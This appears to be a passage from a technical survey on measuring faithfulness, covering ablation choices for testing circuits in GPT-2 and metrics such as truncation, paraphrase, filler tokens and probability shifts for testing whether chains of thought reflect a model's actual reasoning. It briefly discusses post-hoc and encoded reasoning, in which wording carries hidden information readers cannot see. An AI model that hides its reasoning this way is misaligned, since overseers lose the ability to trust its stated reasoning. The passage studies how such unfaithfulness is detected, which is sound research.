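All of these methods may hurt performance in ways that have little to do with the information they remove. Li and Janson, in *Optimal ablation for interpretability*, distinguish two ways a replacement value can hurt performance. Deletion is the loss of the information the original activation carried about the prompt. Spoofing is the effect of false information in the replacement, which can make the model treat the prompt as a different one or give later components a combination of signals that never occurred in training. A measure of a component's contribution should include the effect of deletion but not that of spoofing.

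Their solution is to insert the constant that does the least damage:

a* = the constant a that minimises the average of L(output with the component set to a, intact output)

The average is over the task's prompts, and L is a loss such as KL divergence. Li and Janson find a* by gradient descent, starting from the component's average activation. Because a* is the same for every prompt, it gives later components no information about the particular prompt.

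Li and Janson prove that no replacement chosen independently of the prompt can do less damage than a*. A random replacement does the average of the damage its possible constants would do, and an average can't be lower than the smallest value in it. If zeros or averages hurt the model more than a* does, lost information can't explain the excess, because a* carries no information about the prompt either. Li and Janson attribute the excess to spoofing.

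Li and Janson ablated single attention heads and MLPs in GPT-2 small on the indirect object identification task. For the median component, optimal ablation did 11% as much damage as replacing activations with zeros, 18% as much as replacing them with resampled activations, and 33% as much as replacing them with averages. If their reasoning is right, most of a typical component's apparent importance under the older methods comes from the replacement values.

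The effect is also large for whole circuits. Li and Janson searched for the best circuit of each size under each method. At 1,000 edges, the loss under optimal ablation was 88% lower than with resampled activations, 62% lower than with averages and 32% lower than with paired corrupted prompts. The circuit that Wang and colleagues built by hand also compared better under optimal ablation. Under the other methods, an automatic search found smaller circuits with 84% to 85% less loss than the manual circuit, while under optimal ablation the best circuit of the same size had only 29% less. Li and Janson count this in favour of their method because the manual circuit was the result of careful study. But they are assuming that the manual circuit is about right, which is what a faithfulness test is supposed to find out.

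Optimal ablation picks its constants to make the loss low, so a lower loss is not in itself evidence that a circuit is faithful. The constants also carry information about the task, even though they are the same for every prompt. In the Greater-Than task, a constant could simply favour endings in the nineties, which are right for almost any starting year, and the circuit would get credit for a guess that came from the constant. Subtracting the score of an empty circuit with its own optimal constants would remove some of this credit, which is a good reason to report that baseline with the loss.

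In the benchmark by Mueller and colleagues, circuits found using paired corrupted prompts did better than circuits found using averages or the constants learned by optimal ablation, and the latter two did about equally well. But the benchmark scored every circuit using paired corrupted prompts, so the search that had used the same replacement values had an advantage, as Mueller and colleagues acknowledge. They also learned the constants separately instead of together with the circuit, because the full method required too much compute. The experiment shows that it helps to search with the replacement value used in the final test, but it doesn't establish which value is best.

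### Retesting the 87%

Miller and colleagues compared seven earlier studies and found that no two had used the same combination of ablation choices. They then kept the circuit for indirect object identification fixed and varied the test.

| Change to the original test | Effect on the share of logit difference recovered |
|---|---|
| Ablate edges instead of heads | Much higher, with a median well over 100% |
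| Insert resampled activations instead of averages | Lower |
| Ablate at all token positions, ignoring those the circuit specifies | Lower |
| Average over more three-name sentences | Higher |
| Test only sentences that mention the giver first | Higher than with the recipient first |
| Average the percentages of the individual prompts | Higher |

Whether a test ablates heads or edges matters most for the original claim. Wang and colleagues described their circuit as a set of connections, specifying which heads read from which others, but they tested it by ablating the heads outside it. This left every connection among the 26 heads in place, including those their description omits, so they tested a larger circuit than they had proposed. Miller and colleagues also ablated the omitted connections. With the token positions that Wang and colleagues had specified, the circuit's preference for the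 right name was clearly stronger than the full model's. Apparently some of the omitted connections weaken this preference. Miller and colleagues find this result concerning because this version of the test is the closest to the original hypothesis.

Miller and colleagues got lower scores when they replaced activations with resampled ones than when they replaced them with averages. The difference was statistically significant when they ablated heads (p = 0.00001), but not when they ablated edges. The score also rose steadily as they averaged over more sentences than the seven or so per template that Wang and colleagues had used. This is probably because an average over a few sentences still contains traces of the names in them, all of which are wrong answers.

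The circuit also scored higher on sentences that begin "When John and Mary", with the giver first, than on those that begin "When Mary and John". Rai and colleagues report a similar gap for a different circuit, which they found automatically in GPT-2 small using both kinds of sentence. That circuit's ratio was 0.76 when the giver came first and 0.40 when the recipient did. A single score for the task therefore depends on the mix of sentences in the test set.

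To see whether this sensitivity was specific to one circuit, Miller and colleagues also retested a circuit for completing Python documentation in a four-layer model. When they ablated edges, the score was much higher with average activations than with resampled ones. Enforcing the token positions in the circuit's description lowered the score, the opposite of its effect on the earlier circuit. This suggests that the circuit's components also matter at positions the description leaves out.

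### Averaging over prompts

A faithfulness ratio for many prompts can be the average circuit score divided by the average full-model score, or the average of the ratios for the individual prompts. The two can be very different:

| | Prompt 1 | Prompt 2 | Prompt 3 | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Full model's logit difference | 4 | 4 | 0.5 | 2.83 |
| Circuit's logit difference | 3 | 3 | 1.5 | 2.5 |
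| Ratio | 75% | 75% | 300% | 150% |

The ratio of the averages is 2.5 / 2.83, or 88%, which puts the circuit somewhat below the model. The average of the ratios is 150%, which puts it half again above the model. The third prompt causes the discrepancy. The circuit misses the model's score by 1 on every prompt, but on the third prompt 1 is twice the model's score.

Wang and colleagues used the ratio of averages to get their 87%. When Miller and colleagues averaged the individual ratios instead, the result was substantially higher. They also found that the circuit matched the model on average but not on many individual prompts. The middle half of the ratios covered a range of up to 50 percentage points, and a few outliers were in the tens of thousands of percent. Miller and colleagues argue that a good circuit's ratios should have a small spread, because otherwise very high and very low values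 may balance out to a good average. For example, if the full model scores 4 on two prompts and the circuit scores 8 and 0, both ways of averaging give 100%.

Wu and colleagues consider most of this spread harmless. The scores fluctuated just as much with a separate circuit for each prompt, so the spread doesn't arise because one circuit has to serve many different prompts. On one prompt about subject-verb agreement, unfaithfulness was 0.27 for a circuit of 31 edges and rose to about 80 for larger circuits, although adding edges should make a circuit better. The extreme values mostly came from prompts on which the full model hardly showed the behaviour, so the denominator was close to 0. The plain gap between circuit and model, before dividing, instead tended to be larger on prompts with strong behaviour.

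Division is only part of the explanation, because a circuit of a given size also captures a smaller share of the behaviour on weak prompts. Wu and colleagues attribute this to what they call selective contribution scaling. When a prompt elicits the behaviour more strongly, the contributions of the most important edges grow a lot, while those of the minor edges stay nearly the same. The minor edges therefore account for more of the total on a weak prompt. A small circuit leaves these edges out, so it misses a larger share of the behaviour, although there is little behaviour to capture on such prompts.

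Wu and colleagues conclude that a faithfulness score should be lenient on prompts where the behaviour is weak, so they recommend the ratio of averages. This equals the average of the individual ratios weighted by the full model's score on each prompt. In the example the weights are 47%, 47% and 6%, so the 300% has little effect. They also point out that the usual search methods, which average each edge's importance over all prompts, look for a circuit that explains the total behaviour, and that the ratio of averages measures how well the circuit does this. Hanna and colleagues had gone further for one task, in which GPT-2 small has to name the category a word belongs to, by discarding every prompt on which the model's probability difference was below 0.1.

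The case for leniency on weak prompts is good, but the ratio of averages also lets errors in opposite directions cancel. In the example, the circuit scores 1 too low on two prompts and 1 too high on the third, so the total shortfall is only 1 out of 8.5, or 12%. Adding up the sizes of the errors gives 3 out of 8.5, or 35%. This version is just as lenient on weak prompts, but a circuit that scores 8 and 0 where the model scores 4 and 4 would get an error of 100% instead of 0%. The measure that Wu and colleagues recommend ignores the sign only after summing, so it still lets errors cancel. Leniency is also wrong for studying why a model is uncertain or fails, because it gives less weight to those prompts.

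### Sampling noise and vanishing denominators

Even with every choice fixed, a ratio would differ on a new set of prompts. To estimate by how much, Rai and colleagues drew 200 prompts with replacement from a circuit's 200-prompt test set and computed the ratio, then did this again and recorded the difference between the two ratios. They repeated this for 2,000 pairs and called the 95th percentile of the differences the noise floor.

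Across 49 combinations of model and prompt type, the median floor was 5.6 percentage points. Floors ranged from 1.3 points for Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct on arithmetic to 21.9 points for Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct on a task that requires tracking which object is in which box. For GPT-2 small on indirect object identification, they were between 3.1 and 9.6 points. If the noise is roughly bell-shaped, a floor of 5.6 points corresponds to a standard error of about 2 points for a single ratio, and halving that error would take four times as many prompts.

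Rai and colleagues used the floors to decide whether a circuit found on one type of prompt still works on another. In the box task, they took a circuit found on prompts about the eighth box and tested it on prompts about the fourth. It scored 5.9 points lower than the circuit found on the fourth-box prompts, just over the floor of 5.3. Without the floor, a reader could not tell that this loss is borderline. In Llama, a circuit found on prompts about the first box scored 39 points lower on eighth-box prompts than the circuit found on those prompts, well above the floor of 12.2.

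One case had no usable floor. When the boxes had colours instead of letters, the empty circuit in Qwen scored almost the same as the full model, so the denominator m(N) − m(∅) was close to 0. The estimated floor was about 122 points. The circuit found on these prompts had a ratio of 0.57, and a circuit from a different type of prompt had a ratio of 2.49. Rai and colleagues, who had found the first circuit, excluded the comparison.

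The faithfulness ratio is unstable when its denominator, the full model's score minus the empty circuit's, is near 0. A change of 0.1 in the circuit's score moves the ratio by 2.5 percentage points if the denominator is 4, but by 100 points if it is 0.1. The denominator can be small even when the model does the task well, because the corrupted prompts may leave the model's preference for the right answer intact. Weighting the prompts differently won't help if the denominator is near 0 for the data set as a whole. The experimenter needs to either use corrupted prompts that remove the behaviour or report the difference between the circuit's and the model's scores without dividing.

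These floors cover only the variation from the choice of test prompts, not the variation from searching for the circuit again on new data or from changing the ablation.

### Different questions or errors of measurement

By changing the test, Miller and colleagues moved typical scores from below 0% to above 100%, far more than a noise floor of 3 to 10 points. They conclude that the ablation partly determines the task a circuit must perform, so a circuit that is right for one replacement value may be wrong for another.

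Their best evidence is a model whose mechanism is known exactly. The tool Tracr turns a short program into the weights of a tiny transformer. One such model reads a string of characters and outputs, at each position, the proportion of characters so far that are an "x". Its attention head in the second layer has a connection to the input that carries only one thing the head uses, the position of each token. Because positions are the same in every string, replacing the values on this connection with those from another string changes nothing, and the circuit can leave the connection out. Replacing them with zeros removes the positions and makes the model fail, so the circuit has to include the connection.

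Both answers are correct, as anyone can check against the program. The difference is whether working out the positions counts as part of the task. Conmy and colleagues tested three automatic search methods on this model. They took the circuit for zeros as the correct one, although all three methods searched with resampled activations or an approximation to them, so the methods seemed to make errors. Miller and colleagues instead compared the methods with the circuit for resampled activations, and adapted two of them to work on edges. All three then recovered the correct circuit perfectly, both in this model and in a second one that reverses a sequence.

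The same reasoning applies to the flower sentence. A circuit tested with zeros has to compute that a name comes next, whereas averages over three-name sentences already supply this information. Mueller and colleagues similarly point out that if a corrupted prompt replaces a name with a random one, the circuit only has to rank the right recipient above a random name, which is easier than producing the recipient's name from scratch.

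But this explanation doesn't fit all the variation that Miller and colleagues found. If a circuit is a list of edges, ablating heads doesn't test what the researchers claimed, and Miller and colleagues say that such a circuit calls for edge ablation. A small averaging set estimates the average less accurately than a larger one, so the variation due to set size is ordinary measurement error rather than a matter of interpretation. The gap between the two name orders is a fact about the circuit, and reporting a separate score for each order would show it.

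The hardest case is the difference between averages and resampled activations when both come from the same three-name sentences. Both keep what the sentences share and remove what varies, so in terms of information they set the circuit the same task. They still give different scores, because averaging inserts a blend that may never occur in the model, while resampling inserts a specific wrong name. Li and Janson treat the damage from such side effects as an error that a better replacement value would reduce. A researcher could defend resampling as a stricter test of whether the circuit still finds "Mary" when the rest of the model favors another name. That is a reasonable thing to test, but it measures robustness to false information, and a low score doesn't show that the circuit lacks anything the model needs to name the recipient.

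## Answer-change rates and probability shifts for chains of thought

Researchers who test chains of thought often record only whether the model's final answer changes. This doesn't require access to logits, and the result is easy to report as a share of questions. But the answer-change rate misses drops in confidence that don't change the answer, so other researchers measure how much the answer's probability shifts.

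### The four interventions

Lanham and colleagues tested a 175-billion-parameter model fine-tuned as an assistant on eight sets of multiple-choice questions. They sampled 100 chains of thought, averaging four sentences each, per question and altered them in four ways.

Inserting mistakes into the chain of thought tests for post-hoc reasoning, as truncation does in the example of the Huhulians' televisions. A second model rewrites one sentence to include an error, and the tested model writes the rest of the reasoning from there. In the Huhulian question, the altered sentence puts the share of owners with four or more televisions at 20% instead of 24%. The model then calculates 20% of 30%, gets 6%, which is not an option, and chooses C, 4.67%. The original answer was D, 7.2%, so the test counts the reasoning as used. But D is slightly closer to 6% than C is. If the model had chosen the nearest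 option, it would have answered D again, and the test would have counted the reasoning as ignored even though the model had followed the mistake. The test can also miss an effect if the model notices the error and corrects it, or if the rewritten sentence contains no real mistake. Lanham and colleagues estimate that at least 80% of the rewrites contained a plausible mistake.

Paraphrasing a chain of thought can test for encoded reasoning, in which the wording or punctuation carries information that helps the model but that readers can't see. Lanham and colleagues had a language model reword the beginning of the chain of thought without seeing the question, and the tested model continued from there. They reworded only the beginning because the last sentences usually name the answer. Accuracy stayed about the same, which suggests that the exact wording wasn't what helped the model.

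Lanham and colleagues used filler tokens to test whether the benefit of a chain of thought comes only from the extra computation that a longer text allows. They replaced the reasoning with strings of dots of various lengths, up to the length of the longest reasoning text for the question. Accuracy didn't improve, and on two tasks it fell slightly. This is evidence against a benefit from length alone, but a model could still do hidden computation while writing real sentences, which resemble its training data much more than long rows of dots do.

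| Intervention | Failure it tests for | Main measurement | Sign of the failure |
|---|---|---|---|
| Truncation | Post-hoc reasoning | Agreement with the original answer | The answer stays the same |
| Inserted mistake | Post-hoc reasoning | Agreement with the original answer | The answer stays the same |
| Paraphrase | Encoded reasoning | Accuracy | Accuracy falls |
| Filler tokens | Benefit from extra computation alone | Accuracy | Accuracy rises with more dots |

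Later researchers kept the interventions but reinterpreted some of the results. In *The Reliance Hypothesis*, Resck, Sun and colleagues (2026) count a changed answer after a paraphrase as evidence of faithfulness, although the original test counted it as evidence against. Their paraphrases altered much of the text and changed the answer in 16% of cases, twice as often as their inserted mistakes, so they treat paraphrasing as damage. That is reasonable if the paraphrases lost content. They also argue that the original interpretation would make some languages look more faithful on one test and less faithful on another, but this is a weaker reason because the tests detect different failures and their results don't have to agree.

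*CASE* (Wang, Yao and colleagues, 2026) turned the filler test into an answer-change rate, where a higher rate counts as more faithful. On the easy science questions of ARC Easy, Llama-3.1-8B changed its answer in 4% of cases when dots replaced its reasoning, but in 96% when counterfactual reasoning from another model replaced it. The model hardly needs its own reasoning, yet it follows reasoning that leads to a different answer. As with circuits, the score depends largely on the choice of replacement. Qwen3-8B changed its answer in 54% of cases with dots, and measuring how much of this the dots themselves caused would require another baseline.

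### The same-answer curve and the area over it

Truncation gives a whole series of answers for each reasoning text. The same-answer curve plots how often the answer after a truncated text matches the answer after the complete one. To reduce the curve to one number, researchers scale the length of the text to run from 0 to 1 and compute

area over the curve = 1 − area under the same-answer curve

A larger area means that the model needed more of its reasoning to reach its answer.

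Suppose a set of four-sentence texts has same-answer rates of 0.5, 0.6, 0.8, 1 and 1 after zero to four sentences. Each sentence takes up a quarter of the horizontal axis. If straight lines connect the points, the four strips under them have average heights of 0.55, 0.7, 0.9 and 1, so the area under the curve is 3.15 / 4, or 0.79, and the area over it is 0.21. The answer-change rate with no reasoning is 50% for the same data.

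Very different curves can have the same area. If the rate stayed at 0.76 until the last sentence and then rose to 1, the area would again be 0.21, but about a quarter of the answers would depend on the last sentence, while none do in the first example. The area also can't reach 1 with this method, because the rate is always 1 for the complete text. The maximum is lower for shorter texts, at 0.875 for four sentences and 0.75 for two.

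Lanham and colleagues calculated the area separately for each text length and weighted the results by how common each length was.

| Task | Area, truncation | Area, inserted mistakes | Accuracy gain from reasoning, in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| AQuA (algebra) | 0.44 | 0.52 | 15.32 |
| LogiQA (logic) | 0.26 | 0.31 | 1.02 |
| MMLU (exam questions) | 0.12 | 0.21 | 3.77 |
| HellaSwag (text completion) | 0.12 | 0.23 | −4.69 |
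| TruthfulQA (misconceptions) | 0.11 | 0.20 | 4.38 |
| OpenBookQA (science) | 0.07 | 0.15 | 2.71 |
| ARC Challenge (science) | 0.05 | 0.11 | 2.28 |
| ARC Easy (science) | 0.02 | 0.07 | 0.77 |

On AQuA the reasoning changed the answer more than 60% of the time, and on the last three tasks less than 10%. Lanham and colleagues found little correlation between the area and the gain in accuracy. LogiQA has the second-largest area, but reasoning raised accuracy there by only a point, and it lowered accuracy on HellaSwag. The ordinary correlation between the truncation and accuracy columns is about 0.7, but without AQuA it is about −0.1. A model can change its answer often without improving, because some changes replace a right answer with a wrong one.

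Lanham and colleagues compared models of different sizes using only how often a model's answer differed with and without reasoning, a measure that had ranked the tasks much as the area did. On seven of the eight tasks, a model with 13 billion parameters changed its answer more often than the one with 175 billion. They interpret this as less faithful reasoning in the larger model. It may also mean that the larger model could more often answer without written reasoning.

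### Agreement or accuracy

"Area over the curve" can also refer to a different quantity. Sivakumaran, Yu and colleagues (2026), in *Balancing Faithfulness and Performance in Reasoning via Multi-Listener Soft Execution*, take the term from Lanham and colleagues but describe measuring accuracy after each fifth of the reasoning, instead of agreement with the original answer. The two quantities differ when the model is wrong. If a model picks a wrong option before reasoning and never changes it, the same-answer curve is 1 throughout and the area over it is 0, as it should be for post-hoc reasoning. The accuracy curve is 0 throughout, so the area over it is 1, the best possible score.

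Sivakumaran and colleagues give no formula, and their numbers don't quite fit this description. Qwen3-14B answered 31.3% of the questions in one benchmark correctly, so the area over its accuracy curve should be at least 0.69, unless truncated reasoning led to better answers than complete reasoning. They report 0.58. They may have rescaled the curve or left out some questions.

The choice matters for their main finding, a trade-off between faithfulness and accuracy. When they trained Qwen3-14B only to write reasoning that other models could follow to the same answer, the area rose by 0.054 on average and accuracy fell by 3.2 points. When they trained it only for correct answers, the area fell by 0.040 and accuracy rose by about 2.8 points. But a loss of 3.2 points at every truncation would raise an accuracy-based area by 0.032 even if the model used its reasoning as before. The measure could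 therefore produce part of the trade-off, though probably not all of it, since the models' acknowledgement of inserted hints showed a similar pattern. Their final method, which combines both kinds of training, raised the area by 0.033 and accuracy by 1.8 points, so a loss of accuracy can't explain that gain in area.

*Large Reasoning Models Are (Not Yet) Multilingual Latent Reasoners* (2026) avoids the confusion by calling the accuracy-based quantity the "Area Under the Truncation Accuracy Curve". It also tracks how often the truncated text already contains the right answer, which helps distinguish a model that can answer without the remaining reasoning from one that copies an answer it has already written.

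### Flips, probability shifts and log-probability shifts

Let z be the probability of the model's original answer after the intact reasoning, and z′ its probability after the intervention. Resck and colleagues define three measures:

- probability shift = z − z′
- log-probability shift = ln z − ln z′
- answer flip = 1 if another option is now the most likely, and 0 otherwise

The average of the flips over many questions is the answer-change rate.

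If damaging the reasoning on a two-option question lowers the probability of the original answer from 0.95 to 0.55, the probability shift is 0.40 and the log-probability shift is 0.55, but the answer doesn't flip. If the probability instead falls from 0.51 to 0.49, the shifts are only 0.02 and 0.04, but the answer flips. An answer-change rate counts only the second case as a change, although the first intervention had a much larger effect. Resck and colleagues reduce this problem by counting a flip only if another token leads by more than 0.05, so the fall from 0.51 to 0.49 would not count in their data.

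Siegel, Camburu and colleagues (2024), in *The Probabilities Also Matter*, had made a similar argument about explanations that a model writes alongside its predictions. Earlier tests changed the input and recorded only whether the predicted label changed. Siegel and colleagues instead measured the total shift in the probabilities of all labels, and found that it captured aspects of faithfulness that the earlier tests missed.

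The two shifts differ mainly when the original answer becomes very unlikely. If its probability falls from 0.9 to 0.01, the probability shift is about 0.89 and the log-probability shift is 4.5. If it falls from 0.9 to 0.0001, the probability shift is still only about 0.90, but the log-probability shift is 9.1. The probability shift also can't exceed z, so an answer that starts at 0.4 can lose at most 0.4. The log-probability shift has no such limit, so a few extreme cases can dominate an average. Resck and colleagues set a floor of −25 for log-probabilities because their number format couldn't represent lower values reliably. One text whose answer falls from near certainty to this floor adds as much to the total as 25 texts with a shift of 1. At most 0.4% of their texts reached the floor under any intervention.

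### The measures compared in eight languages

Resck and colleagues used all three measures to test whether models rely more on their reasoning when they can't recall the answer. If so, they should rely on it more for knowledge questions in languages with less training text. The researchers gave four open models 1,347 questions in each of eight languages, from English to Yoruba. Half the subjects, such as medicine and world religions, required knowledge, and the other half required mathematics or logic.

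They also used four interventions, which differed somewhat from the originals. Truncation kept the first third of the reasoning, and the filler test replaced every character of it with a dot. To insert a mistake, they had another model replace one word with its opposite and left the rest of the text unchanged, whereas Lanham and colleagues had the tested model continue from the mistake. To paraphrase, they had that other model reword the first three quarters of the reasoning and the tested model write a new ending.

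Across individual reasoning texts, every pair of measures had an ordinary correlation of at least 0.67 under every intervention. The two shifts ranked the texts almost identically, with rank correlations between 0.92 and 1.00. This agreement is nearly inevitable when models are so confident. The median probability of the original answer rounded to 1.00, and when z is 1, the shifts are 1 − z′ and −ln z′, which always rank texts in the same order. Agreement would be less certain for models whose original answers vary more in probability.

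The rank correlation between the shifts and the flip was lower, at 0.48 for inserted mistakes and 0.64 for paraphrases. When these two interventions lowered the answer's probability, they usually left the answer unchanged, and all such cases have a flip score of 0.

For the main test, Resck and colleagues estimated how much each measure changes with every tenfold increase in the text available in a language. They then subtracted the trend on reasoning questions from the trend on knowledge questions. Their hypothesis predicts a negative difference. The difference was negative in eleven of the twelve combinations of measure and intervention, and statistically significant in seven (two for the flip, two for the probability shift and three for the log-probability shift). The one positive difference was 0.003, for the flip under paraphrasing.

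These twelve results are not twelve independent confirmations, since the three measures describe the same answers and all results rest on the same eight languages. The matching signs also hide a disagreement about the filler test:

| Measure, filler test | Trend on knowledge questions | Trend on reasoning questions | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Probability shift | −0.014 | 0.021 | −0.034 |
| Log-probability shift | −0.15 | 0.08 | −0.23 |
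| Answer flip | −0.002 | 0.023 | −0.026 |

All three differences are significant and negative. But the hypothesis is that models rely more on the chain of thought for knowledge questions in languages with less text, and only the log-probability shift shows a significant trend on those questions. For the answer-change rate, nearly all of the difference comes from reasoning questions, where answers changed less often in languages with less text.

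Resck and colleagues also correlated the measures with the amount of text in a language for each model separately. For Qwen2.5-7B, the gap between knowledge and reasoning questions was −0.08 with the probability shift, −0.09 with the log-probability shift and 0.01 with the flip. The gap nearly disappeared with the flip, but it was already small with the other two measures. The other three models had gaps between −0.24 and −0.52 even with the flip.

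### Scoring single steps for training

A log-probability shift can also serve as a training signal. Swaroop, Chaudhary and colleagues (2025), in *LIFT*, replace one step of the reasoning with an irrelevant fact from a similar subject, let the model write a new continuation, and compute

s = ln p(original answer, original reasoning) − ln p(original answer, altered reasoning)

A score of s means the alteration made the original answer eˢ times less likely. At s = 0.5 it is 1.6 times less likely, and at s = 8 about 3,000 times. A negative score means the answer became more likely. On a true-or-false question, any score above 0.69 implies a flip, because the original probability was at most 1 and falling by more than half puts it below 0.5. A flip can also occur with a low score, such as when the probability falls from 0.51 to 0.49.

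Swaroop and colleagues train only on altered texts with scores from 0.5 to 8. The model typically ignores or corrects the altered step when the score is below this range, and the text is usually incoherent when the score is above it. A very large effect may therefore only mean that the intervention made the text incoherent.

In one example, the question is whether it would be unusual to play happy hardcore, a kind of dance music, at a funeral. Before this training, every step of Qwen3-4B's reasoning had a score of 0.000. Afterwards the average was 3.017, so replacing a step made the answer "True" about 20 times less likely. The question is easy because it includes a description of happy hardcore and the fact that funerals are somber. The trained model depends on its reasoning, but one could also say that an irrelevant sentence now makes it much less likely to answer an easy question correctly.

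They also calculated the score in two other ways. The static version replaces the step but keeps all the later ones, and the truncation version removes the step and everything after it. Averaged over steps and questions, the scores for Mistral-7B on the arithmetic problems of GSM8K were:

| Version of the score | Model trained for accuracy | Model trained with LIFT |
|---|---|---|
| New continuation | 1.16 | 1.71 |
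| Later steps kept | 1.10 | 1.63 |
| Step and later steps removed | 3.95 | 5.32 |

The static score tends to be lower because the later steps may still contain the result. But on SVAMP, another set of arithmetic problems, the model trained for accuracy had a static score of 2.05 and a score of 1.04 with a new continuation, perhaps because writing one gave it a chance to recover.

Swaroop and colleagues take the gains on all three versions as some evidence of a real change, because they trained only on texts with new continuations. But all three versions measure the same drop in log-probability, and would rise if the model just became less sure of its answers without intact reasoning. They also warn that a model trained this way could appear more faithful than it is. They report no significant loss of accuracy, although Mistral's accuracy on GSM8K was 0.41 after LIFT and 0.50 after training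 for accuracy, with error ranges that don't overlap.

### Logit difference and KL divergence on a two-option question

Ye, Wong and colleagues (2026), in *Mechanistic Evidence for Faithfulness Decay in Chain-of-Thought Reasoning*, apply logit difference to chains of thought. They corrupt one step, remove all later steps, and measure the margin between the correct answer's logit and the highest other logit. Their score is the percentage of the margin that is lost:

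NLDD = 100 × (LD(clean) − LD(corrupted)) / |LD(clean)|

For a positive clean margin, this is 100 minus the plain ratio used for circuits, written as a percentage. A score above 100 means the correct answer is no longer the top token. Ye and colleagues first divide every margin by the typical spread of the model's logits to make models comparable, but this constant cancels because it is in both the numerator and the denominator. The division by the clean margin makes the scores comparable, but it causes the same problem as it does for circuits. If the clean margin is 0.01 and the corrupted margin is 0.5, the score is −4,900. They exclude only margins below one millionth, so a case like this would stay in the average.

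Negative scores can still be informative. Gemma-2-9B answered 99% of the questions in a logic test correctly but had an average NLDD of −52.5, so corrupting the reasoning typically made it more confident in the right answer. An answer-change rate can't show this, because the answer stays the same. The score suggests that Gemma's answers depend on its reasoning, but that the intact text lowers its confidence. Ye and colleagues conclude instead that the answers don't functionally depend on the reasoning.

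If two options share all the probability, z determines the whole distribution, and the logit difference is ln(z / (1 − z)). All the measures then depend only on z and z′:

| | 0.95 to 0.55 | 0.51 to 0.49 | 0.9999 to 0.90 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Answer flip | No | Yes | No |
| Probability shift | 0.40 | 0.02 | 0.10 |
| Log-probability shift | 0.55 | 0.04 | 0.11 |
| Drop in logit difference | 2.74 | 0.08 | 7.01 |
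| KL divergence, in nats | 0.41 | 0.0008 | 0.10 |

The answer flips exactly when the logit difference changes sign. The KL divergence is nearly equal to the log-probability shift when the original answer is close to certain, as in the last column, and exactly equal in the limit of z = 1. The drop in logit difference is the log-probability shift of the original answer plus the gain in log-probability of the other option. This gain becomes very large when the other option starts near zero, so the last case has the largest drop in logit difference, while the first case is largest on both shifts and KL divergence. All four graded measures give the same order for interventions that lower the same starting probability.

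With more options, the measures can give different results even from the same starting point. If the probability of the Huhulian answer D falls from 0.9 to 0.5, its probability and log-probability shifts are the same wherever the lost probability goes. The logit difference between D and B falls much further if all the lost probability goes to B than if the other four options share it, and the KL divergence also differs. D remains the most likely answer in both cases, so neither counts as a flip.

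## Baselines for chain-of-thought scores

An experimenter who alters a model's reasoning and measures how often its answer changes needs to know what that rate would be if the content of the reasoning made no difference. Some answers would have changed on a plain rerun, and others change because the altered text no longer looks like reasoning. A habit of picking the same letter, on the other hand, keeps answers from changing. A 40% change rate therefore doesn't mean that 40% of the answers depended on what the reasoning said.

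### Letter bias

In *Chain-of-Thought Unfaithfulness as Disguised Accuracy*, Bentham, Stringham and Marasović (2024) repeated Lanham and colleagues' comparison of model sizes on three families of open models. Both studies count a model as unfaithful if it often gives the same answer with and without reasoning. Lanham and colleagues found that the rate of matching answers followed a V shape as model size increased, with its lowest point at 13 billion parameters.

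Bentham and colleagues found a similar V in the Pythia DPO family, with its lowest point at 1 billion parameters. But the smallest Pythia model has 70 million parameters, and its answers hardly depend on what the options say. The right answer is always A in TruthfulQA's original order, and this model scored 100% without reasoning, but 26% after the options were shuffled. Its same-answer rate on the shuffled questions was 98% to 100% on all eight tasks because it kept picking the same letter.

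To correct for this, Bentham and colleagues divide:

normalised rate = same-answer rate / N

N is the share of questions on which the model, answering without reasoning both times, picks the same letter before and after a random shuffle of the options. With this correction, the V in the Pythia models became much flatter, but the rate for Llama 2 still rose with model size. The normalised rate also tracked accuracy. Across all models and tasks, a straight-line fit between the rate and accuracy had an R² (the share of variation the line accounts for) of 0.025 with the raw rate and 0.740 with the normalised one. Bentham and colleagues concluded that this raises doubts about using answer changes to measure faithfulness.

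The formula has an odd property, which three invented models on four-option questions make visible:

| Behaviour without reasoning | Same-answer rate | N | Normalised rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Always picks the same letter | 0.9 | 1 | 0.9 |
| Always picks the right answer | 0.9 | 0.25 | 3.6 |
| Guesses at random | 0.25 | 0.25 | 1 |

The perfect model has a low N because a random shuffle leaves the right answer at its old letter only a quarter of the time. N is therefore roughly the agreement that letter habits and chance would produce. The normalised rate is a multiple of that agreement rather than a share of questions. Its maximum is 1/N, which is 4 for the perfect model and 1 for a model that always picks the same letter. A model too weak to answer the questions cannot get a high score, however little it uses its reasoning. Bentham and colleagues found that larger models keep the same letter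 less often after a shuffle, so dividing by N raises the scores of the more accurate models.

The divisor could in principle create a spurious correlation with accuracy, but the paper's tables suggest that it didn't. For the three Llama 2 models on the eight tasks, the raw same-answer rate and the accuracy with reasoning have an R² of about 0.87. Bentham and colleagues also tested a version with no divisor. They showed the options in one order without reasoning and in another order with it, and counted the answers as the same only if the chosen options had the same content. Letter habits can't raise agreement above chance in this version, and R² was 0.862. The raw correlation across all models was near zero largely because small Pythia models combined an accuracy of about 25% with very high agreement, so the divisor mostly reveals a correlation that their results obscured.

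Much of that correlation follows from arithmetic. If a model is right on a share *a* of the questions without reasoning and on a share *b* with it, it must be right both times on at least *a* + *b* − 1 of them. Llama 2 70B got 93% and 91% on ARC Easy, so its same-answer rate had to be at least 84%, and it was 91%. For a model near chance, the formula gives a negative number, so it sets no minimum. Any accurate model will therefore look unfaithful by this measure. Such a model may well not need to write out its reasoning on easy questions, but its accuracy already suggests that.

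Normalising also changes what the score measures. A model that answers A regardless of its reasoning is ignoring that reasoning, and the raw rate of nearly 1 correctly reflects this. The normalised rate measures whether the model had chosen an answer by reading the options. The smallest Pythia model had not, so its low normalised score doesn't mean its reasoning is faithful.

### Damage to the format

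Altering a chain of thought can also change answers by breaking the model's usual pattern. *Why2Speak* (Mendi and Bent, 2026) reports a clear case, in which Qwen3-8B reads part of a group conversation and decides whether to speak or stay silent. When it should have stayed silent, the model spoke 23% of the time with its reasoning mode on and 99% of the time with it off. Anything that pushes the model out of its reasoning mode will therefore change many decisions from staying silent to speaking, regardless of what the reasoning said.

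When Mendi and Bent cut the reasoning off halfway, 27.7% of the decisions changed. When they used neutral filler of matching length instead, 40.3% changed. Nearly all the changes in these tests were towards speaking. They attribute the gap of 12.6 percentage points to content, since the half they kept preserved some decisions that filler did not. The gap is statistically reliable (p = 7 × 10⁻⁸) but much smaller than the raw rates. Without the filler baseline, the 27.7% would look like substantial dependence on the missing half.

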